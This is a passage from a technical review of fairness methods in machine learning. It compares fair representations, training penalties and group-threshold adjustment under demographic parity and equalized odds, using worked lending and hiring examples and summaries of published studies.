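The bound applies to total error, not to the extra error that fairness causes. The ordinary network's errors already add up to 27.5%, so the bound does not prove that parity must increase this network's error. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. The bound was nearly the same at both weights, so the training method probably caused most of that 3.5-point increase.

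The bound matters more when accurate prediction is possible, because for a classifier that would otherwise be perfect, all the error the bound requires is extra. With groups of equal size, accuracy falls by half a point for each point of gap removed, the same rate Kamiran and Calders found for relabeling.

Zhao and Gordon suggest that hiding S can at least bring the groups' error rates closer together. They prove that the difference between those rates is no larger than the sum of three quantities: the errors each group's best rule would still make, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the two best rules. But the detour argument implies that this sum is always at least the difference in base rates. That difference is 19.7 points on Adult, so the theorem cannot guarantee a smaller difference in error rates there. The measured difference in error rates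 stayed near 11 points at every weight.

### Accuracy when the labels are biased

The bound counts any disagreement with the recorded label as an error, even when the label is wrong. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each group, and 60 in each would do the job well. Biased managers recorded only 40 of the 60 good applicants in group 1 as good, so the recorded base rates are 60% and 40%. A classifier that selects exactly the good applicants satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. Measured against the records, it misclassifies 20% of group 1, the lowest error the bound allows, but these are all good applicants whom the managers mislabeled.

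However, a classifier that selects the 40 applicants recorded as good and adds 20 of the other 60 at random would also have a recorded error of 20% in group 1, so we can't tell it apart from this classifier using the records. On average, about 13 of its 20 extra choices would do the job badly, and it would still reject about 13 good applicants. Biased labels therefore weaken the objection that parity reduces accuracy, but showing that a particular classifier corrects the bias requires better evidence about who was mislabeled.

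### When different people apply

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that if a representation allows any decision other than treating everyone the same, it violates demographic parity for some population.

The proof starts with a rule that approves at least one person and rejects at least one other. If these two belong to different groups, then in a population made up only of people like them, the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, a gap of 100 percentage points. If they belong to the same group, the rule must treat any person from the other group differently from one of them, and a population made up only of people like that pair has the same gap.

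Such a population is unlikely, but ordinary changes can also create large gaps. Suppose Z has two values, A and B, and each group is split evenly between them when the bureau trains the encoder. A bank that approves everyone with code A has no parity gap. A year later, the bank opens a branch near a large employer, and 80% of its applicants from group 1 have code A, while group 0 is still split evenly. The bank now approves 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a gap of 0.3, although neither the encoder nor the bank's rule has changed.

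Lechner and colleagues note that university applicants differ between universities, degree programs and years, and loan applicants between lenders, branches and loan sizes. They say their results conflict with earlier, more optimistic papers because those papers rely on an assumption, often unstated, that the producer has access to the population on which someone will later measure fairness. For example, LFR's definition of parity refers to a random member of each group without specifying the population.

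The published version, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), repeats a misleading example from the earlier version. A producer has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that fairness at the branch depends on the ratio 80/37, which the producer cannot know. But parity compares the two groups' approval rates, so the producer does not need this ratio. If half of each group has code A, a branch that approves applicants with code A can expect to approve about 40 of the 80 and 18 or 19 of the 37.

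Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that parity holds exactly when a model's overall approval rate does not depend on the groups' sizes. For example, if a model approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1 grows from none of the population to all of it, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points.

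Small numbers make the measured gap less reliable. With 80 and 37 applicants, a branch using perfectly clean codes would often have a gap of about 10 points in either direction by chance.

### Changes that preserve one kind of fairness

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyzes population changes in which a group's base rate rises or falls, but people with the same label in that group keep the same mix of features. After such a change, a classifier that satisfied equalized odds still satisfies it exactly, but one that satisfied demographic parity may not.

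The first bank in the earlier example with codes A, B and C illustrates the difference. In both groups, 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have code A, but the base rate is 40% in group 1 and 60% in the other group. Suppose a recession lowers group 1's base rate to 20%. If the bank approves only code A, it still approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. But its approval rate for group 1 falls from 40% to 30%, so the parity gap doubles from 10 to 20 points.

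A data producer usually cannot know in advance which kind of change will occur. If the new branch attracts a different kind of repayer, equalized odds can fail as well. Taturyan and colleagues train classifiers whose guarantees cover a range of group sizes, but for parity they assume that each group's distribution stays fixed, so their guarantee would not cover the change from 50/50 to 80/20.

### Random codes and the price of a universal guarantee

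The theorem concerns encoders that always give the same person the same code. Random encoders can limit the gap in every population. Under local differential privacy with ε = 0.22, a bank's chances of approving any two people differ by at most 11 percentage points, so the approval rates of any two groups also differ by at most 11 points.

But a guarantee that covers every population limits useful distinctions, such as the one between repayers and defaulters, as strictly as unfair ones.

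### Several tasks

For equalized odds, knowing the population is not enough, because the condition also depends on the labels. Lechner and Ben-David consider two tasks for the same population, with labels that are neither identical nor exact opposites. They prove that no representation can do both of the following, unless the groups' base rates are equal in both tasks:

- allow a perfect classifier for each task
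- ensure that every possible classifier satisfies equalized odds for both tasks

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and an employer wants to predict who will stay in a job for a year.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repay and stay | 45 | 30 |
| Repay and leave | 15 | 10 |
| Default and stay | 10 | 15 |
| Default and leave | 30 | 45 |

If Z allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and job retention, the bank could lend only to people who will stay in their jobs. It would approve 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. But the employer could hire only people who will repay. Among those who would stay, it would hire 45 of 55 (82%) in group 0 and 30 of 45 (67%) in group 1, which violates equalized odds.

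The general proof uses the same table. The bank's rule satisfies equalized odds only if the two groups have the same ratio of stayers to leavers among repayers, and the same ratio among defaulters. The employer's rule satisfies it only if the two groups have the same ratio of repayers to defaulters among stayers, and the same ratio among leavers. Together, these conditions force the four rows to have the same proportions in each group, so the groups must have the same base rates of repaying and of staying.

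The 2021 version of the theorem is false because it did not exclude tasks with exactly opposite labels. For example, a representation that contains only the repayment label allows perfect predictions of both repayment and default. Everyone with the same label is represented identically, so every classifier that uses this representation satisfies equalized odds for both tasks.

The theorem protects against malicious users, who might apply strange rules such as hiring by creditworthiness. If perfect prediction is possible, a user who cares only about accuracy will predict perfectly and so satisfy equalized odds anyway.

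No representation can guarantee equal positive predictive values, even for a single task, if base rates differ between groups. As Lechner and Ben-David point out, every representation allows a user to approve every loan applicant. The share of approved applicants who repay then equals each group's base rate, for example 60% in one group and 40% in the other.

### What approximate fairness can achieve

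Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, ask what a producer can promise about unknown tasks if the population does not change and approximate fairness is enough. They describe a representation by two numbers:

α = total variation distance between the codes of group 0 and group 1

β = 1 − total variation distance between the codes of people with Y = 0 and Y = 1

A low α means that Z hides the group well, and a low β means that it predicts the label well. They prove that each of seven measures of unfairness is at most a constant times the larger of α and β. The constant depends on the measure, the base rates and the groups' sizes. The seven measures are the parity gap, the differences in true positive and false positive rates, the average of those two differences, and three measures of calibration (whether a given score means the same thing in both groups).

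Accurate prediction helps because it separates people by label. If β is zero, repayers and defaulters never share a code. If α is also zero, each code is equally common in both groups, so repayers in both groups have the same mix of codes, and no classifier can treat one group's repayers differently from the other's. A representation with a low α and a high β can still allow very unequal error rates, as happened at the second bank in the earlier three-code example.

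When base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero. Shen and colleagues derive a minimum for β, but it is loose. With groups of equal size, base rates of 60% and 40%, and α = 0, their minimum is 0.04. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies a minimum of 0.2, because the two groups' error rates must average at least 10% and β is twice the lowest balanced error in predicting the label.

To test the theory, Shen and colleagues trained encoders without labels, using an MMD penalty, and then trained classifiers on the codes. They used the Adult dataset and MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic arm. In MPI3D, S was the object's color, which was unrelated to the labels. The limits on unfairness are in brackets.

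| Dataset and label | Balanced accuracy on the label | Parity gap (points) | Difference in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 68.1% | 2.9 (14.6) | 3.8 (100) |
| MPI3D, object shape | 84.6% | 0.6 (1.4) | 0.7 (33.6) |
| MPI3D, background color | 96.1% | 0.2 (1.4) | 0.4 (10.6) |

The classifiers treated groups roughly equally on the Adult dataset, but the upper bound on the difference in true positive rates was 100 percentage points, the largest difference possible, so it guaranteed nothing. The bounds became useful only when the label was easy to predict and unrelated to the sensitive attribute S. Lending and hiring data rarely meet either condition.

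Shen and colleagues argue that weak guarantees matter less when Z predicts a label poorly, since nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate model. This is not very convincing, because a lender can profit from a model that is only somewhat better than guessing. The limits are also not certificates in the earlier sense, since they rely on a trained network's estimate of α, which may be too low. The producer cannot calculate β without the user's labels.

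The theory doesn't contradict the two-task theorem, which concerns perfect classifiers and exact equalized odds. A producer can use it to offer a guarantee for unknown tasks, but the guarantee must be conditional on how well Z predicts each user's label.

### Groups that the producer did not name

Z can be independent of sex and independent of race but still reveal their combination. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and an encoder gives each person one of two codes. The table gives the share of each group with code A.

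| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 80% |
| White | 80% | 20% |

Suppose a representation gives code A to half of all women and half of all men, and to half of Black people and half of white people. An auditor who tested sex and race separately would find that no classifier using the codes could have a parity gap on either. But a bank that approves only applicants with code A could still accept 20% of Black women and 80% of white women. This can happen because variables can be independent in pairs without being independent all together, which Lechner and Ben-David mention in connection with features.

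The remedy is to treat each combination as a separate group, as Song and colleagues did with age and sex. But ten yes/no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people would contain about ten from each, far too few for a useful certificate. The loss in accuracy can also grow, because the largest difference in base rates between combined groups is at least as large as the difference for sex or race alone.

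No producer can protect every conceivable group. The people to whom an encoder assigns code A are themselves a group, and a bank that approves only applicants with code A accepts everyone in that group and nobody else. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve protection before the producer can build or certify an encoder.

Lechner and Ben-David prove that adding the same feature can make an accuracy-seeking user's decisions more fair or less fair, depending on the other features. Suppose a bank wrongly approves a third of defaulters in each group, and a new feature lets it identify those defaulters in group 0 only. The false positive rates become 0 in group 0 and one third in group 1. If the bank had made these mistakes only in group 0, the same feature would have equalized the rates.

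An extra feature can never reduce the largest unfairness a malicious user can cause, but it can raise that unfairness from zero to the maximum, as with age and area.

### A guarantee for a known population

Lechner and colleagues describe the search for representations that are fair for every task as "basically a futile effort". Their proofs support this claim for a guarantee that covers every population, or one that ensures exact equalized odds on different tasks without limiting accuracy. But they accept that a parity guarantee is possible for a population that the producer has sampled. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) likewise describes an invariant representation as one that does not encode group membership on a particular dataset.

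Lechner and Ben-David recommend that anyone who claims to guarantee fairness specify which tasks and populations the claim covers. For a parity certificate, this means stating at least the population, the date of the sample and the groups compared. For equalized odds, it also means stating the label.

A producer can also allow for some change in advance. By the detour argument, this time applied to distributions of codes:

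new largest gap ≤ old largest gap + change in group 0 + change in group 1

Each change is the total variation distance between a group's old and new mix of codes. If a certificate limits the gap to 10 points and each group's mix changes by at most 5 points, the new gap is at most 20 points. In the example where group 1's mix changed from 50/50 to 80/20, the formula gives 0 + 0 + 30 points, which equals the gap that appeared.

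To use this formula, the bureau needs new data on S to measure how each group has changed. Watching the overall mix of codes is not enough. If group 0 moves from 50/50 to 20/80 while an equally large group 1 moves from 50/50 to 80/20, half of all applicants still have code A, but a bank that approves only code A now has a 60-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

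## Comparison with training constraints and output adjustment

A bank that controls its own model needs only that model to treat its applicants fairly, rather than a guarantee for every classifier that anyone might build. It can make the model fair by changing how it trains the model or by correcting the model's outputs.

### Adding a penalty during training

A common in-training method adds a penalty to the objective:

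minimize (prediction error) + λ · (unfairness)

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for fairness. The parity gap, like the balanced error rate, is hard to minimize directly with gradient-based training, so designers use smooth substitutes. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, tested penalties on the difference between the groups' average scores, penalties on the statistical dependence between scores and S (such as HSIC), and adversaries trained to predict S from the model's predictions. Penalizing the difference in average scores has the same weakness as LFR's parity term, because groups with equal averages can still have very different approval rates.

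### Fairness as a series of weighted problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid substitutes by changing what each decision costs. Normally a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. To reach demographic parity, they add a surcharge δ to every approval in the favored group and a discount to every approval in the other. The adjustments must balance:

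P(S = 0) · δ₀ + P(S = 1) · δ₁ = 0

With groups of equal size and a surcharge of 0.2 for group 0, the costs are:

| | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Cheaper decision | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group 0, would default | 1.2 | 0 | Reject | 1.2 |
| Group 1, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group 1, would default | 0.8 | 0 | Reject | 0.8 |

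The weight is the difference between the two penalties. Any training algorithm that accepts weighted records can solve this problem without being modified for fairness. The method then measures the new classifier's gap, raises the extra penalty if group 0 is still ahead, and trains again. Reweighing, by contrast, calculates its weights once from the labels and does not check the resulting model.

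The result is the collection of classifiers from these rounds, and the bank picks one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture's error is close to the lowest that any such mixture can achieve under the constraint. For most types of classifier, the part of this gap due to sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The sampling error in the fairness constraint is larger for smaller groups.

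With two groups, a bank that wants a single classifier can try many values of the surcharge and keep the best result. With four groups, this grid search must cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which takes too much computation. The method compares each group with the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) therefore warns users of one software version that two groups can differ by up to twice the limit the user enters.

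The classifier does not need S when someone applies, but it can use features that predict S. If it did receive S, then with the costs above it would approve people in group 0 whose chance of repaying was above 60% and those in group 1 whose chance was above 40%. Suppose it receives the postcode instead, and 80% of southerners belong to group 0 and 80% of northerners to group 1. The average surcharge is then 0.12 in the south and −0.12 in the north, so the cut-offs become 56% and 44%. The rule was meant to help group 1, but it raises the cut-off for members of group 1 who live in the south.

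### Group thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues leave the model alone and choose a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a bank's model gives 200 applicants these scores:

| Score | Group 0, repay | Group 0, default | Group 1, repay | Group 1, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 4 | 25 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Low | 6 | 24 | 5 | 31 |

The most accurate rule approves only people with high scores. It approves 80% of repayers in group 0 but 62.5% in group 1. It also approves 10% of defaulters in group 0 and 15% in group 1. The next table shows the most accurate rule under each fairness condition and its average number of approvals.

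| Condition | Group 0, repayers and defaulters approved | Group 1, repayers and defaulters approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 and 4 | 25 and 9 | 40 |
| Demographic parity | 48 and 4 | 31 and 21 | 46 |
| Equal opportunity | 48 and 4 | 32 and 23 | 47 |
| Equalized odds | 37.5 and 6 | 25 and 9 | 52.5 |

The bank also approves a random 60% of group 1's medium scorers to meet demographic parity, or 70% to meet equal opportunity. If scores were finely graded, two fixed cut-offs would be enough to meet either condition.

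Equalized odds usually requires randomization even with finely graded scores, because a single cut-off in each group rarely matches both error rates. Here the score predicts repayment less well in group 1, so no rule based on it can give group 1 the same error rates as group 0. The bank has to make its decisions about group 0 less accurate instead. One way is to approve a random 75% of group 0's high scorers and a random 25% of its medium scorers.

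Hardt and colleagues applied such rules to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a lender profits from a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them do not default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. In the small example above, demographic parity causes fewer mistakes than equalized odds, so the ranking of the rules depends on the data and on how much each kind of mistake matters.

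### When correcting the outputs is not enough

If a model's scores are the true probabilities of repayment given X and S, Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting them produces the most accurate classifier possible under equalized odds. If the scores are slightly off, the loss is small:

extra loss ≤ 2√2 · d

Here d is the largest difference, over all groups, labels and cut-offs, between the share of people with that group and label whose actual scores are above the cut-off and the share whose ideal scores are. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.028.

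*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that adjusting a model's outputs after training can be much less accurate than training under the fairness constraint. Suppose half of all applicants repay, group membership matches repayment 95% of the time, and one other feature matches it 90% of the time, independently of group among people with the same repayment outcome. A model that outputs only decisions is most accurate if it follows group membership and ignores the other feature. Its outputs then contain no information beyond group membership, so adjusting them can equalize error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes half of the decisions wrong. A model trained to satisfy equalized odds would use only the other feature and be wrong 10% of the time.

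Predicting probabilities would have avoided the problem. In group 1, the chance of repaying is 99% with the feature and 68% without it. In group 0, it is 32% with the feature and under 1% without it, so cut-offs of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 reproduce the best fair rule. But Woodworth and colleagues prove that a model restricted to few features can fail in the same way even if it outputs scores. They recommend constraining the training first, then correcting the remaining unfairness on fresh data. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also finds that, when all features are available, in-training methods can do at least as well as output adjustment on equalized odds.

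### The three stages side by side

| | Cleaned representation | Training constraint | Output adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | None | Control of its training | Its outputs |
| Labels (Y) | For equalized odds, or to preserve accuracy on a known task | Yes | Yes, except to equalize approval rates alone |
| S while fitting the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S at decision time | Depends on the encoder | Usually no | Usually yes |
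| Unknown tasks | A parity guarantee carries over | No coverage | No coverage |
| Strength of guarantee | Every classifier that uses only Z, if certified | One model, up to sampling error | One model, up to sampling error |
| Accuracy cost | Usually the highest | Lower | Lowest if scores are accurate |
| Transparency | Low for neural codes, higher for FARE's cells | Low | High, because anyone can read the thresholds |
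| Who can undo it | A user with S or the original features | A user who retrains, or who has S and the scores | A user who drops the thresholds |

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) show how to undo a training constraint without retraining. They take the scores of a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing and use it to find out how accurate a fair model could have been without its constraint. A bank that knows S could use the same technique to restore the gap the constraint removed.

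The main advantage of a certified representation Z is that a bank that receives only Z can't discriminate by group. If the bank also knows each applicant's group, it can discriminate regardless of what Z contains.

### Head-to-head tests

Researchers have studied in-training methods the most. A 2024 survey of 341 studies, cited in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, counted 212 that used in-training methods, 123 that used pre-processing and 56 that used output adjustment. Yet a large comparison of all three stages by Cruz and Hardt favors output adjustment.

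Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, relabeling and group thresholds on Adult, COMPAS, law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census. They gave every method access to the sensitive attribute S. Their method matched or beat the others within statistical error. Reweighing balanced accuracy and fairness well but often left a substantial gap between groups. Relabeling was often both less accurate and less fair than an available alternative. Group thresholds removed the gaps almost completely, but sometimes made more errors than the new method did at the same level of fairness.

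*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested Feldman and colleagues' column-by-column repair and three in-training methods on five datasets, each split at random into training and test sets ten times. No method was consistently best, and fairness varied surprisingly from one split to the next. One dataset, on firefighters' promotions, had only 118 people, so a test set of one third contained about 39. Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. A support vector machine trained on repaired data was consistently more accurate when the data had two race categories instead of several.

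Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, preparing the data the same way for every method. Consistent preparation was overdue, because the accuracy reported on Adult in a few earlier papers on pre-processing and representation learning had differed by up to 17 points. The HSIC penalty gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, especially on tabular data, but did less well on images. Adversaries that received only the model's predictions gave erratic results.

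They also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness. On German credit, an ordinary model's parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across runs. On ACSEmployment, the gap was only 0.6 points, which leaves almost nothing for a fairness method to remove.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 settings, using five ACS tasks and a survey of medical spending. For each ACS task, they combined standard models with LFR, correlation removal and three in-training methods, including both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' approach. They tried 50 random configurations of each of the 20 combinations. They took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to allow different amounts of unfairness. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of equalized odds violation,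 within 95% confidence intervals.

LFR could reach high fairness, but only with a large loss of accuracy. Correlation removal also gave poor trade-offs, although on two of the five ACS tasks the most accurate model after unprocessing was trained on data it had transformed. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods sometimes produce more accurate models than ordinary training because they use more computation. The main version of Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees.

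This is strong evidence for thresholds when one organization has one known task, tabular data and permission to use S, but weaker evidence against representation learning in general. LFR is from 2013 and aims for demographic parity, while Cruz and Hardt judged it on equalized odds. They also measured the fairness of models trained for accuracy, not the largest gap a malicious user could produce.

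None of the four comparisons tested the reuse of cleaned data:

| Comparison | Pre-processing methods | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Reweighing, relabeling | One per dataset |
| Friedler and colleagues | Feldman and colleagues' repair | Two for COMPAS, treated as separate datasets |
| Han and colleagues | None, though they count LAFTR as in-training | Five for ACS data and three for one set of face photographs, with separate models |
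| Cruz and Hardt | LFR, correlation removal | Five for ACS data, with separate models |

The transfer experiment of Madras and colleagues tested reuse, and LAFTR's codes led to fairer classifiers on new tasks than a network with an output penalty did. But the experiment did not test setting new thresholds for each task, which a hospital with labels and S could have done. Kenfack and colleagues' 2026 comparison of FairTFM with LFR and correlation removal helps a data producer choose an encoder, but it doesn't show whether thresholds would serve a bank better.

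### FRAPPÉ: a training penalty in a separate module

Supporters of data cleaning often describe it as modular, since someone can add it to a system without rebuilding the model. Output adjustment has the same advantage, but traditional versions need S for every applicant and cover only certain definitions of fairness. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, remove both restrictions. They keep the original model and add a correction T that depends on the applicant's features:

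fair score(x) = original score(x) + T(x)

To train T, they minimize:

(average difference between the fair and original scores) + λ · (unfairness)

The unfairness term can be any penalty designed for use during training. Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for linear and logistic regression, this objective differs from the usual in-training objective only by a constant, so both have the same solution for every λ. In linear regression, for example, if the original model is the best linear fit, with a mean squared error of 0.10 on the training data, and another linear model's outputs differ from its outputs by 0.03 in mean square, the second model's error is exactly 0.13. Minimizing the difference from the original model's outputs therefore also minimizes the error on the training data.

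The proof does not cover neural networks, but in tests on several datasets FRAPPÉ matched the in-training versions of three penalties. A simple linear correction was enough even when the original model was a three-layer network. On Adult, producing the full trade-off curve for one penalty took 11.7 minutes, including training the original model, compared with 85.4 minutes for the in-training version. A bank that changes its definition of fairness has to retrain only T.

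FRAPPÉ also did better when few records included S. In-training penalties tended to overfit those records. In the hardest case on Adult, the in-training method struggled to beat a baseline that ignored the model for randomly chosen people and gave them the favorable outcome, while FRAPPÉ's version still worked well.

These results weaken the claim that only data cleaning is modular. A cleaned representation still differs in that it can constrain users who have not agreed to cooperate. FRAPPÉ's correction is specific to one model and one task, and a bank using it can switch it off. The correction also relies on proxies for S. On the Adult dataset, it was closely related to marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex.

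AdapFair, the method of Huang and colleagues, edits the inputs, as fair representation learning does, but it edits them to suit one fixed classifier, which makes it similar to output adjustment. It needs the classifier's gradients as well as its predictions, so it works with fewer kinds of classifier than FRAPPÉ, which can also be used with random forests. It transforms each group's inputs differently and therefore needs S for every applicant.

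### Effects on the people concerned

In the score table above, a third of medium scorers in each group repay, but under the demographic parity rule a medium scorer in group 1 has a 60% chance of a loan and one in group 0 has none. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that this conflict is inherent in output adjustment. If the original scores depend on group, a correction that removes the dependence must treat some people with equal scores differently, unless it treats everyone the same.

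Randomization adds differences in treatment within a group. Under the equalized odds rule, the bank rejects a quarter of group 0's high scorers, 92% of whom would repay, while it approves a quarter of the group's medium scorers. Agarwal and colleagues' method also leaves some decisions to chance, because it may apply different classifiers from its collection to two identical applicants. A single classifier that doesn't use S treats people with identical features identically, but it may penalize applicants for living where the other group lives.

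A cleaned representation can have any of these effects, depending on whether the encoder uses S or adds noise. The effects are harder to notice because a rejected applicant would have to examine the encoder as well as the bank's model.

A method can also reach equality by making one group worse off without helping the other, which critics call levelling down. In the example, group 0 loses an average of 10.5 good loans under equalized odds, and group 1's results do not change. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an equalized odds classifier must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. In their credit data, it also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group. They argue that the lower accuracy gives lenders a reason to collect better data about the hardest-to-predict group. Better data may help future applicants, but not the reliable borrowers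 whom the bank turns down in the meantime.

Allowing a small difference between groups reduces the harm. If the bank in the example lets each error rate differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups, wrong decisions fall from 52.5 to 47.5. Cruz and Hardt provide software that finds the best thresholds for any allowed difference.

Demographic parity can cause levelling down too, depending on the lender's costs. When a bad loan and a missed good one cost the same, the bank reaches parity by approving 18 more people in group 1. But if a bad loan costs twice as much, the cheapest solution is to cut group 0's approvals from 52 to 34, and nobody in group 1 gains. The approval gap is zero in both cases, so a regulator who wants to detect levelling down needs each group's approval and error rates from before and after the change.

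Cleaned data can lead to the same outcome, since hiding S often removes information that helped identify reliable borrowers in both groups. The data producer may not know this has happened, because only the user sees the decisions.

### Conditions that favor each stage

Group thresholds are the best starting point for an organization that wants to be fair, has accurate scores and reliable labels, and is allowed to use S for each decision. They require little computation, are easy to inspect and are hard to outperform in tests. For a US lender, the last condition is the main obstacle, because openly applying different cut-offs to different ethnic groups risks a disparate-treatment claim.

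If the organization may use S only while it develops the model, a training constraint or FRAPPÉ is more suitable. FRAPPÉ is better when retraining takes a lot of computation or few records include S. A training constraint is safer when the original model is too crude to correct, as in Woodworth and colleagues' example.

A cleaned representation makes sense when the decision-maker is not trusted to be fair, or when many users need the same data and the producer doesn't know their tasks. The goal should then be demographic parity, since equalized odds would require each user's labels. Users can often recover the sensitive attribute S from uncertified codes, so the producer also needs a certificate, along with some assurance that users have no other data about the same people.

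An intermediary could adjust outputs instead of data. The bank would send each applicant's score to the credit bureau, which knows S, and the bureau would apply the threshold for the applicant's group and return a decision. The bank would keep its original features and might lose less accuracy than with cleaned data. But it would have to accept the bureau's decisions as binding, and the bureau would need repayment records to equalize error rates. The legal objection to separate thresholds would remain.
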